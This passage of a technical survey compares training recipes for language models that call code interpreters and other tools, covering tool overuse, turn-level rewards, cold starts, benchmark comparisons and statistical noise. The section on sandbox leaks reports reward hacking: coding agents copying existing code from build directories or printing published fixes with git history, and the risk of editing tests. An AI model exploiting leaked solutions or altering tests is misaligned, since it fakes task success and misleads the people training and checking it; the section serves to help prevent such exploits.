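The paper reports 18% fewer calls for this model, but the whole reduction comes from question answering, where the main tool is search. Calls in mathematics rose slightly. Overuse is clearest on the grade-school problems, where the model solved 90.2% without tools before training but still made about one call per problem after EAPO. One possible reason is that the tool-free rollouts followed a prompt that forbade tools, so the model had little practice in choosing not to use them. EAPO did somewhat better with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose calls in mathematics fell from 1.13 to 0.97.

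Other models call tools too rarely. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that only about 20% to 35% of rollouts called a tool during GRPO training on tasks that combine images and text. A reward for calling a tool would raise that share, but the model could earn it with a useless call. The paper's method instead resamples from the point of a tool call. If a quarter of rollouts use a tool and 30% of those succeed, the chance that at least one of eight ordinary rollouts uses a tool and succeeds is $1 - (1 - 0.25 \times 0.3)^8$, or 46%. If all eight are continuations that use the tool, with the same success rate, the chance rises to 94%. For a code interpreter, Cheng and colleagues avoided call rewards by training on problems hard enough to make code worthwhile.

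### Rewards for each turn

Some training methods reward every turn in a rollout to show the model which turns helped. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, report that this can lower performance by up to 14 percentage points. They trained models to handle airline customers' requests by looking up and changing bookings. A call that matched the reference solution earned 1.0, a lookup 0.3, any other change to the database 0.1 and an error −0.1.

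The lookup reward backfired. Lookups got an average advantage of +0.05 from their own reward, but −0.65 once the trainer added the advantage for the final outcome. Training therefore discouraged the steps that the reward was there to encourage. Modecrua and colleagues call this misalignment, and their abstract blames it for the loss. The full results for Qwen3-30B-A3B are less clear:

| Training | Reward | Steps | Success rate |
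|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 58.0 |
| GRPO | Final outcome | 480 | 54.0 |
| Turn-level GRPO | Final outcome | 60 | 68.0 |
| Turn-level GRPO | Every turn, initial values | 187 | 54.0 |
| Turn-level GRPO | Every turn, recalibrated | | 69.5 |

The 14 points are the difference between 68% and 54%, but the two runs also had different learning rates and lengths. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to the learning rate, 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns and only 5%, less than one point, to misalignment. The ordinary GRPO run, which had no turn rewards, also fell to 54%.

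To fix this, they compared successful and failed rollouts and rewarded only the kinds of turn that differed between them. Lookups were equally common in both, so lookups received no reward. The recalibrated version beat the outcome reward by 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test conversations, which is a small gain for the extra design work.

Other results are mixed. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), simple turn-level rewards lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on multi-turn tool use from 35.6 to 33.0. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a reward at the end of a text adventure game with more frequent rewards. With PPO, the score fell from 0.41 with the end reward to 0.29 with a reward about every three steps, but rose to 0.58 with one at almost every step. With another algorithm, RLOO, both denser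 schemes raised it from 0.35 to 0.55. The game can check for progress towards its goal, but a mathematics problem rarely has such checkpoints, so a turn-level reward there would have to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the code ran.

If a trainer wants to add extra terms to the reward, giving them only for correct answers is safer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends this after a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But Lin and Xu's bonus failed even though it was limited to correct answers, so the trainer still has to keep normalisation from enlarging the extra term.

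### Copying the solution from the sandbox

A model that can run code can also exploit an outcome reward, because the sandbox may contain the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) documents this in the training of a coding agent that edits software projects and is rewarded for passing tests. In a training environment called CodeWorld, the model found an existing implementation in `build/lib`, where Python's packaging tools leave copies of source code. It copied the file into the target directory and earned the reward without writing the code itself. On a repair task during evaluation, the model used `git show` to print the published fix from the project's history, then made the same change.

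Penalizing errors or surplus calls would not have caught this, because copying a file takes few calls and produces no errors. The solution has to be kept out of the sandbox. *Maco-RL* removed the project history, build files, installed copies of the project and duplicate source folders that could reveal it. It also isolated the protected test files and restored them, so that the model couldn't raise its score by editing the tests.

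Such leaks are easy to miss because a successful exploit looks like progress on the reward curve. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents in its repair tasks also obtained published fixes, and that building a project with the reference solution applied can leave traces of that solution. Its developers deliberately searched for exploits and found many that they had not seen in training and that their clean-up procedures didn't cover. They also audited rollouts throughout training.

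A sandbox for mathematics has less to leak, but the same rules apply. A program shouldn't be able to read the file of reference answers, search the web for the problem or find variables left by another rollout. Shang and colleagues run their answer checker on the same service as the model's programs, because slow checks would otherwise hold up training. This is safe only if the programs cannot reach the checker's files or memory.

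The checker can also be wrong without interference. Shang and colleagues found that common checkers fail to recognise $(a+b)(b+c)(c+a)$ and $(a+c)(c+b)(b+a)$ as the same expression, which would penalise a correct rollout. They therefore trained only on problems with integer answers. Integers are easy to compare but also easier to get right by accident, so a faulty program will sometimes earn the full reward.

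## Starting from a base model or from demonstrations

A reward can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally, so the result depends heavily on the starting model. Zero RL starts from a base model, while a cold start first fine-tunes the model on example solutions that call the interpreter.

### What each start offers

The main argument for a cold start is that reinforcement learning needs early successes. Suppose a rollout has to open a code block in the expected format, contain a program that runs, use the output and give an answer the checker can read. If a base model manages each step half the time, only one rollout in 16 completes all four, and about 60% of groups of eight contain none that do. If fine-tuning raises the success rate of each step to 90%, about two-thirds of rollouts complete all four.

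The demonstrations may not need to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO alone reached 35.0% accuracy, while GRPO after fine-tuning on eight examples that had the form of a solution but corrupted content reached 69.3%.

Advocates of zero RL argue that imitation narrows what the model tries. For example, a model trained on solutions that use code only to check a finished answer will rarely write a program to look for a pattern. Xue and colleagues argue that zero RL instead draws on useful reasoning patterns the model learned in pre-training. Zero RL also removes the need to collect demonstrations.

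### Code use without examples

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (Mai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models would start using Python without being shown how. Its method, ZeroTIR, appeared in May, two months after ToRL. ZeroTIR used general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models, whereas ToRL had started from a version specialised in mathematics.

The share of responses with code dipped at first, then rose to 89% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Mai and colleagues attribute the dip to initial difficulties in generating code. This makes sense under an outcome reward, because using code earns little reward while most of the model's programs fail. Response length and accuracy also generally increased with training. Mai and colleagues call these trends a scaling law, but they didn't fit an equation to them.

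With up to 20 calls, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 18.9% for a text-only model trained on the same problems with the same algorithm. The tool-using model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, but that is based on one answer to each of 30 problems, and Xue and colleagues list ZeroTIR at 39.6%. At 32 billion parameters, models trained with up to four calls beat text-only models by only two or three points, and the two kinds of model were trained on different problems.

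Zero RL avoids the demonstrators' habits, but two results count against it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model limited to two calls hardly used code and did no better than its text-only counterpart, so models don't always learn to use code on their own. And when the models did use code, over 90% of their correct answers involved a single call, even though the software allowed more. Mai and colleagues suggest that early attempts at several calls earned poor rewards because the code was bad, so the models settled on one.

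### ReTool's rewritten solutions

The best-known cold start is in *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The team began with written solutions from public datasets, which human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 checked for errors. A language model then rewrote each solution, replacing hand calculations with programs and their output. The team kept only rewrites with consistent formatting and the right final answer. In the counting problem, for instance, a one-line program would replace the paragraph that works out $\lfloor 999/15 \rfloor = 66$, and the argument around it would stay the same.

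They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions for two epochs (passes over the data), then trained it for about 400 steps with PPO and a reward that depended only on the answer. These are the avg@32 scores, including the untrained model's AIME 2025 score from the 2026 conference version of *ReTool*:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Cold start only | 40.9 | 34.5 |
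| Text-only cold start and reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning with the interpreter | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The text-only run took more than 1,000 steps, so the run with the interpreter scored higher in less than half as many. Fine-tuning alone matched text-only reinforcement learning on AIME 2024, which suggests that the demonstrations were useful. But no run used the interpreter without a cold start, so the table doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed to the final 67%.

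During reinforcement learning, the model's average response shortened from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Feng and colleagues attribute this to short programs replacing long calculations. Most of the reduction came early, and responses later grew slightly as the model wrote more varied code. By the end, about 98% of responses contained code, the average amount of code had grown nearly fivefold, and the first program came earlier in the response.

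The model also learned to repair broken programs, although Feng and colleagues had included no demonstrations meant to teach this. In one rollout, a program failed because a function was undefined. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a working version. Such corrections were most common early in training and became rarer as more programs ran the first time.

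### Reasoning patterns in correct answers

To test whether demonstrations narrow a model's methods, Xue and colleagues compared correct answers from ReTool with those from SimpleTIR-32B, which started from a base model. They looked for three patterns, and one answer can contain several of them:

| Pattern | ReTool | SimpleTIR-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive reasoning (solving the problem in steps, with a program for each) | 18.9% | 46.5% |
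| Cross-verification (checking a result with a second program) | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Error correction (repairing a faulty program) | 25.8% | 38.0% |

The gap in progressive reasoning is the best evidence for their argument. ReTool's demonstrations inserted code into solutions already planned in text, so they rarely used one program's output to decide what to run next. ZeroTIR's models usually called the interpreter only once per solution, but SimpleTIR shows that training from a base model doesn't have to lead to this.

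The error-correction figures are harder to interpret. A model can only correct errors it has made, and ReTool corrected fewer as its code improved, so the lower figure could reflect better programming. The percentages also depend on how the language model that did the labelling, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, distinguished one pattern from another.

Greater variety did not bring higher scores. ReTool scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and SimpleTIR-32B scored 59.9%, and the two were nearly equal on AIME 2025, at 49.3% and 49.2%. ReTool had the advantage of starting from an instruction-tuned model, and the two projects also used different algorithms and training problems. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show that the cold start caused the two models to solve problems differently.

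### When the model already reasons well

ReTool's recipe seems to do much less for a model that already writes long, careful solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B trained with the recipe scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. But Li, Tang and colleagues, who developed CoRT, report 72.9% and 59.0% for the same model without tools. They may have allowed longer responses, so the settings aren't identical, but there is no sign of a gain.

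Li, Tang and colleagues describe two habits of reasoning models: they work through a calculation in text before writing code for it, and they check the interpreter's output by hand. To counter these habits, the researchers made 30 demonstrations by inserting hints at relevant points, such as a remark that Python's calculations don't need to be doubted. A model trained from these demonstrations used about half of its code to calculate new results. Another, trained on 800 solutions with only a general hint at the start, used code mostly for checking. The two models had almost the same average accuracy (81.3% and 81.8%), but the first used far fewer tokens.

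Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, ran the most direct comparison of starting points. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking from five different starts:

| Start | Tool use during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Stayed minimal |
| No fine-tuning, and a reward only for correct answers that used a tool | Rose, then often fell back to superficial checks |
| ReTool's examples | Rose, then dropped to a low level |
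| Examples from Yu, Yang and colleagues | Reached about four calls |
| ASTER's 45,000 examples | Stayed high |

Only ASTER's examples led to higher final accuracy than no fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the number of calls in each example. Most solutions in the two unsuccessful sets contain one or two calls, and in ReTool's set only 0.1% contain more than ten. Zhang and colleagues then divided their own examples by number of calls. The 4,000 solutions with at least nine calls gave the best results after reinforcement learning, followed by the full set, the solutions with at most five calls, and those with at most one.

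The number of calls may not fully explain the result, because problems that take nine calls are probably harder and the subsets differ in size. Six passes over the data in batches of 128 give about 190 updates for 4,000 examples and about 1,030 for the 22,000 examples with at most one call. The models trained on the larger subsets may have been fine-tuned too much. Training on 4,000 examples from each subset, matched for difficulty, would separate these explanations.

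A model that has learned to rely on many calls does worse when it is allowed only a few. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 calls at evaluation, a model trained with up to 50 calls scored 83.0%, compared with 77.7% for one trained with up to 10. When they allowed only two, the model trained with up to 50 calls scored 32.3% and the other scored 51.5%. Demonstrations with many calls are therefore a poor choice for a system limited to one or two.

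### Choosing the teacher and the problems

Cheng and colleagues designed their TRICE recipe to teach thinking models to use Python without damaging their text reasoning. Their paper gives the most detailed account of a cold start for such models.

Cheng and colleagues first had to choose a teacher model to write the demonstrations. GPT-OSS-120B, which writes short code snippets, and MiniMax-M2.7, which writes long programs, both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with tools. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on 16,000 solutions from each teacher. On BeyondAIME, the GPT-OSS student averaged 29.3 interpreter calls and 37,200 tokens per response, while the MiniMax student averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens and was less accurate.

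A small model is more likely to write a short program correctly than a long one, and it can use each result to decide what to do next. That may explain the difference, but the teachers also differed in how often they used the tool. GPT-OSS called it on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax on 66.4%.

Next, Cheng and colleagues selected "tool-advantaged" problems, which the teacher solved substantially more often with Python than without it. A problem that depends on one geometric insight would usually fail this test, while one that requires searching thousands of cases would often pass. They then mixed in text-only solutions and finally removed any solution longer than 16,000 tokens. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, where HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament:

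| Fine-tuning examples | HMMT 2025, with tools | BeyondAIME, with tools | BeyondAIME, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| Tool use, random problems | 69.6 | 52.3 | |
| Tool use, tool-advantaged problems | 75.0 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| The same, mixed with text-only solutions | 78.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| The same mix, at most 16,000 tokens | 82.5 | 53.3 | |

Selecting problems where tools help added 5.4 points on HMMT but only 1.2 on BeyondAIME, where all the fine-tuned models scored about the same with tools. The evidence for selecting problems and shortening solutions therefore comes mainly from HMMT, a single 30-problem contest.

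### Losing the ability to reason in text

Fine-tuning only on tool-use solutions cut text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, the model still wrote programs, made up their outputs and reasoned from them. In one response, it repeated nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times until it reached the 81,920-token limit.

About 44% of the text-only responses hit the token limit, compared with none before fine-tuning. If all of these count as wrong, the model got 61% of its finished responses right. This suggests that the model mainly lost the ability to finish text solutions rather than its mathematical knowledge, although the finished problems were probably easier than average. Mixing in text-only solutions cut unfinished responses to 19% and raised accuracy to 49.0%, still five points below the original model.

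The rest of the training was reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues collected about 20,000 problems from competition books and puzzle websites. They removed those with unclear statements, those with answers that a program couldn't check, and those that a strong model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The model practised each of the remaining 4,325 problems both with and without tools. The reward depended only on the answer, and they chose hard problems to encourage tool use.

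After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on BeyondAIME without tools, four points above the original model. Its text-only score on AIME 2025 was still below the original's, at 79.2% compared with 82.5%. With tools, it scored 71.3% on BeyondAIME, compared with about 53% for the fine-tuned models in the table. Most of the progress on these harder problems came after the cold start.

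### When to stop fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues also studied how long fine-tuning should last, using the 30-billion-parameter model. They describe three stages, which they call form, substance and noise:

| Epoch | What the model had learned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To call the tool often, but not effectively | Collapsed |
| 8 | To use the results in its reasoning | Trained stably |
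| 16 | The teacher's incidental habits as well | Collapsed |

In the first stage, accuracy fell while the number of calls rose sharply. In one response, an early checkpoint called a tool that didn't exist, received an error, imported the same library again and repeated the call, continuing this way for more than 80 calls. Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from such a checkpoint amplifies its faulty patterns.

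The checkpoint from epoch 16 collapsed even though it had higher single-sample accuracy than the one from epoch 8. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to its larger training-inference mismatch. They think the model had begun to overfit to the teacher, which made it more likely to produce very improbable tokens after reading tool output.

They therefore choose a checkpoint by its pass@k and response length. Pass@k is useful here because GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ. Suppose one checkpoint always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its single-sample accuracy is 50%, but the rewards within every group are equal, so GRPO can't improve it. Another checkpoint solves every problem 40% of the time. Its accuracy is lower, but about 98% of its groups of eight contain both successes and failures. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also recommends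 pass@k with a large $k$ for predicting the result of reinforcement learning, because high scores after fine-tuning can be misleading.

A model's score just after cold-start fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to its score after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 in text before training. It scored only 54.6% with tools after fine-tuning, but reached 85.0% after reinforcement learning.

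Eight epochs is not a general rule, since Cheng and colleagues used 12 for the 4-billion-parameter model and only 4 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools. They also seem to have run reinforcement learning only once from each of the three checkpoints, so chance may partly explain the collapses. They blame the second collapse on mismatch, so it would make sense to measure mismatch directly before choosing a checkpoint, which takes only a batch of rollouts and no training.

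### Which start suits which model

For a base model of about 7 billion parameters or more, zero RL is a reasonable first choice. Models trained with ZeroTIR and SimpleTIR learned to use code without demonstrations, and those trained with SimpleTIR developed varied ways of using it once void-turn filtering had stabilised training. A cold start might still produce a higher score, as it did for ReTool on AIME 2024, but nobody has compared the two starts on the same base model with everything else equal. Smaller base models have more to gain from demonstrations because they produce fewer working programs by chance.

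A thinking model usually needs a cold start because it already succeeds in text and so has little incentive to call the interpreter. The demonstrations should contain many useful calls, along with some text-only solutions if the model will also have to work without tools. A few poorly chosen demonstrations can be worse than none. Fine-tuning on ReTool's examples, for instance, did not help Qwen3-4B-Thinking outperform the version without fine-tuning.

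A general instruction-tuned model falls between these cases. ReTool shows that a cold start on rewritten solutions can work well for such a model, at least with 32 billion parameters. But a cold start doesn't guarantee stable training, and in Hao and colleagues' experiments, small function-calling models did better when supervised and reinforcement steps alternated.

A large model may need very little preparation before reinforcement learning. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning. It combined the two skills with a system prompt that told the model to make several tool calls while reasoning. The resulting rollouts were unreliable, but some were good enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

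The better starting point also depends on the task. *AdaReasoner* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to use visual tools. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding a cold start raised scores by 24.9 points on a visual planning task and 19.8 on jigsaw puzzles. Both tasks have well-defined solutions to demonstrate. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning alone may be better for open-ended tasks, where a fixed set of examples is more likely to leave out a good approach.

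## Measuring the gain over text-only reasoning

A tool-using model's score depends on its starting checkpoint, training problems and reward as well as on the interpreter. To find out how much the interpreter adds, researchers compare the model with text-only reasoning in four ways:

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model, interpreter on and off | How much this model relies on the interpreter | Whether a model trained only for text would need it |
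| Two models trained alike except for the tool | What the tool adds under one training recipe | Whether the gain holds for other recipes |
| A tool-trained model and published text-only models | Which available model scores higher | How much of the gap comes from the tool |
| Models given equal tokens, time or money | Whether the tool is worth its cost | Any costs the researchers left out |

### The same weights with and without an interpreter

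Cheng and colleagues tested their trained TRICE models both ways, with eight attempts per question. The table also includes the original Qwen3 thinking models, which reasoned only in text:

| Model and benchmark | Original, text only | Trained, text only | Trained, with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| 4B, BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| 30B, AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
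| 30B, BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |

Turning the interpreter on raises these scores by 10 to 17.5 points. On BeyondAIME, the trained models score about 17 points higher than the originals, but 4 to 5 of those points come from improved text reasoning. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 17.5 points higher with the interpreter than without it, but this overstates the benefit because the model's text-only score fell during training. Its gain over the original model is 14.2 points.

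Bai and colleagues also list scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with and without code. Its average over five benchmarks rises from 27.3% to 40.2% when it can run programs. Most of the gain comes from the harder benchmarks. Its score rises from 8.1% to 25.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 75.0% to 78.8% on MATH500.

Models that haven't learned to use an interpreter can do much worse with one. Xue and colleagues report that the base model Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 fell from 51.9% to 18.0% when they prompted it to use code. Before training, comparing a model's scores with and without the interpreter probably measures mostly how well the model handles the format for calling it.

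Turning the interpreter on also changes the prompt, which probably explains why the untrained Qwen3 thinking models lost 4 and 8 points on BeyondAIME with a tool they hardly used. Cheng and colleagues collected 400 tool-enabled responses per model, so those losses amount to about 16 and 32 correct answers. An instruction-tuned 30-billion-parameter model made 1.38 calls per response and lost more, falling from 51.3% to 39.5%. A control with the tool prompt but a disabled interpreter would show how much of such a loss comes from the prompt rather than from the tool.

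### Training two models alike

Li and colleagues trained text-only baselines for ToRL and report that ToRL beat them on AIME 2024 by 14 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 points with the 1.5-billion one. The baseline results appear only as smoothed training curves, not in the main results table, and there is no separate list of the baselines' settings. Each model gave one answer per problem, so a 14-point lead is about four problems.

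Even if the two runs shared every other setting, they took different amounts of time. A training step took 118 seconds without the tool, 237 seconds with one call allowed and 288 seconds with two. The text-only run could have made about 200 steps in the time the one-call run took to make 100. This matters if the text-only model was still improving when the comparison ended.

ToRL's main table also contains an error. It lists an average of 62.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the five scores in that row average 56.1%. The lead over Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with code is therefore 8.7 points instead of the stated 14.7.

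Xue and colleagues report that SimpleTIR scores 50.5% on AIME 2024 with tools, compared with 22.1% for a text-only model. Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B, but it's hard to check how well the rest of their training matched. The main results table doesn't include the 22.1%, and its only 7-billion-parameter model trained for text-only reasoning is SimpleRL-Zoo, at 15.6%. A figure labels the text-only run "DAPO" but doesn't give its training problems or length limit.

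The 28-point gain also isn't due to the interpreter alone. Without void-turn filtering, the tool-using model peaked slightly below the text-only run. One could separate the two effects by applying a similar filter to the text-only run, dropping responses that never reach an answer. At 32 billion parameters, the tool-using model's lead over text-only DAPO is smaller (59.9% against 50.0%), and a different group trained the DAPO baseline.

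ZeroTIR's matched pair of 7-billion-parameter models, described in the previous section, is better documented. The model with the interpreter scored 12 points higher than the text-only one. Bai and colleagues also trained a text-only counterpart to ETIR, but published its results only as pass@k curves.

### ETIR against published models

ETIR's headline result compares it with models that other groups had trained. These are the strongest rivals in Bai and colleagues' main table:

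| Model | Code | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | No | 81.2 | 62.8 | 18.8 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 37.6 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | No | 79.2 | 64.2 | 31.3 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 39.3 |
| ToRL-7B | Yes | 83.8 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 50.5 |
| ETIR | Yes | 86.4 | 74.2 | 42.3 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 52.7 |

ETIR leads Oat-Zero, the best text-only model, by 13.4 points. The two models also differ in training recipe, and such differences can matter as much as the tool. In the 2025 version of the paper, Bai and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3-8B, and that model averaged 66.3%. Changing the starting model therefore added 13.6 points, slightly more than ETIR's lead over Oat-Zero.

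ToRL, which also used an interpreter, scored 11.2 points above Oat-Zero and only 2.2 below ETIR, so most of ETIR's lead over text-only models can't come from its own training techniques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 12.9 points higher with the interpreter on than off, and ZeroTIR's matched pair differed by 12. These comparisons have different weaknesses but show similar gaps, so the interpreter probably accounts for most of ETIR's 13.4-point lead over Oat-Zero.

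Scores for the same model can differ greatly between papers. On AIME 2024, Li and colleagues list SimpleRL-Zero at 33.3% and ToRL at 43.3%, based on one answer per problem. Bai and colleagues used 16 answers per problem and got 18.3% and 37.9%, which widens ToRL's lead from 10 points to nearly 20. Anyone comparing published models should rerun them all under the same settings.

### Tokens, running time and re-reading

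Long text-only reasoning can beat a short solution with code. Bai and colleagues compared ETIR with two long-reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlymMATH:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ETIR | 34.4 | 1,726 |
| Qwen3-8B, limited to 10,000 tokens | 33.0 | 9,705 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.7 | 13,831 |

The distilled model, which was trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, is 10 points more accurate but writes eight times as much. Which is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. The comparison with Qwen3-8B is less informative because that model's average response length is so close to the limit that many of its responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer.

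Neither row compares the models at equal token usage. Eight ETIR attempts would take about 13,800 tokens, about as many as one attempt by the distilled model. An equal-token comparison could therefore use ETIR's most common answer from eight attempts and the distilled model's single answer. Voting would help on problems where ETIR's most frequent answer is correct, but it could hurt on the others.

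The table also leaves out the time spent running programs and re-reading context. A server normally keeps its intermediate calculations for the text it has already processed. If it discards them while a program runs, it has to process the whole context again before the model can continue. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on the inefficiencies of tool use, proposes a measure of efficiency that includes this reprocessing. It adds up the work of reading the context and generating text in every turn, and expresses the total as an equivalent number of input tokens. In a test of 100 samples, this total tracked actual running time much better (a correlation of 0.93) than the number of output tokens did (−0.38).

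For ETIR, re-reading probably changes little. With two calls and a 1,700-token response, the server would re-read at most about 3,400 tokens plus the question, and reading a token takes much less compute than generating one. Re-reading could matter more for models that call the interpreter often. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 29 calls and 37,200 tokens per response. If the calls were evenly spaced and the server kept nothing between them, it would re-read about 540,000 tokens per response.

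Giving a model an interpreter may be cheaper than using a larger model. With Python, the 30-billion-parameter TRICE model scored 82.5% on BeyondAIME, compared with 76.8% for text-only DeepSeek-V3.2 and 71.8% for a text-only Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues compare only accuracy, so any saving in money or time is unknown.

### Problems where code helps little

Code improved ETIR's accuracy substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only marginally in geometry. Bai and colleagues suggest that geometry depends more on setting up the problem correctly than on calculation. The evidence is limited because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems across the four categories and OlymMATH has 100.

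Two AIME 2024 problems attempted by SimpleTIR's 7-billion-parameter model show why geometry may be too broad a category. One asks for the radius of the sphere inscribed in a tetrahedron with known edge lengths. The radius is $3V/S$, and there are standard formulas for the volume $V$ and surface area $S$. The model programmed these and correctly got $20\sqrt{21}/63$. The other problem involves chains of tangent circles in a triangle, and the difficulty is finding how the circles relate to the triangle. The model programmed a wrong relation and got an inradius of about 2.14 instead of $192/5$, or 38.4. Sorting problems by how much calculation remains after the set-up would probably predict the benefit better than sorting them by subject.

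*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, May 2026), a broader test of eight systems with and without tools, also found little benefit in mathematics. With tools, average accuracy fell by 3.3 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 2.4 on MATH and about half a point on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Search, by contrast, raised accuracy by 26 points on short factual questions.

Search-R1, which learned only to search, lowered the GSM8K average considerably. It lost 14 points, while the other seven systems lost an average of 1.8. GSM8K and MATH also left little room for improvement. Li, Song and colleagues had tried to keep only hard GSM8K problems by screening them with Qwen3-4B, but the same model then scored 90% on the selected problems without tools. It scored 94% on MATH.

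Omni-MATH is a better test because it is far from solved. GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 60.0% on its 500 problems, a drop hard to attribute to chance. Lack of training with an interpreter doesn't fully explain the drop, because Tool-Star, which learned to use both search and Python, also fell, from 19.0% to 15.2%. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that running code helps only if the model first translates the problem into a correct program.

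They also found that tools reduced token use on MATH and Omni-MATH without improving the answers. That could still be worthwhile if the savings outweigh the time and money spent running the programs. Their measure of tool efficiency doesn't show whether they do. It divides each answer's score by its number of tool calls and averages the result over responses with at least one call. A model that solves an easy problem without tools and then runs one unnecessary program gets a perfect score. The difference in accuracy per extra second or dollar would be more useful.

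### How much of a gap is noise

On a 30-problem exam such as AIME 2024, each problem is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points when the same model answered the exam 20 times. Scores averaged over many attempts vary much less. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), repeated avg@32 scores on AIME, each averaged over 32 attempts, had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points.

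More attempts do nothing about the choice of problems. Suppose a model always solves half of all AIME-style problems and never solves the rest. Its score on one exam depends on how many of the 30 happen to be ones it can solve, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points, however often it takes the exam. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images, calls this the dominant source of uncertainty in benchmark scores and warns that repeated runs on the same questions can't measure it.

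Comparing two models problem by problem reduces the uncertainty, because an unusually hard exam lowers both scores. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two models' scores on problem $i$, and $\bar d$ its average over $n$ problems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

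Suppose a text-only model solves 12 of 30 problems and a tool-using model solves 16, a gap about the size of ToRL's. Suppose also that the tool-using model solves five problems the other misses, and misses one the other solves. The gap is 13.3 points, with a paired standard error of 7.9 points. Treating the two scores as independent would raise the standard error to 13.0 points. Even with pairing, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of the six problems on which they differ, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time.

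*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons because they increase precision without further testing, but they require scores for each problem, and most of these studies publish only averages. SimpleTIR's 28-point gap on AIME 2024 is large enough to distinguish from noise without a paired comparison. Even if the two scores were independent and the problems varied in difficulty as much as possible, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points. ETIR's 4.4-point lead over ToRL on the same exam amounts to little more than one problem.

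None of this accounts for chance differences between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out that repeated sampling from one checkpoint does not show whether another training run would produce a similar model. Three runs in the *Consensus* study had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but Dong and Qin's paired runs, described earlier, differed by much more. Tool-use training sometimes collapses, so its results probably vary more than those of stable text-only training.

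### Memorised and nearly solved benchmarks

ETIR, ToRL and SimpleTIR all started from Qwen2.5 models, whose pre-training data may have included some of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this by cutting off the end of each problem. With the complete statements, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68.5% of MATH-500. With only the first 40% of each statement, it gave the correct answer to 31.0%. On AIME 2024, its score fell from 18.3% to 14.2%. A model can hardly work out the answer from an incomplete problem statement, so it must have memorised many of these problems.

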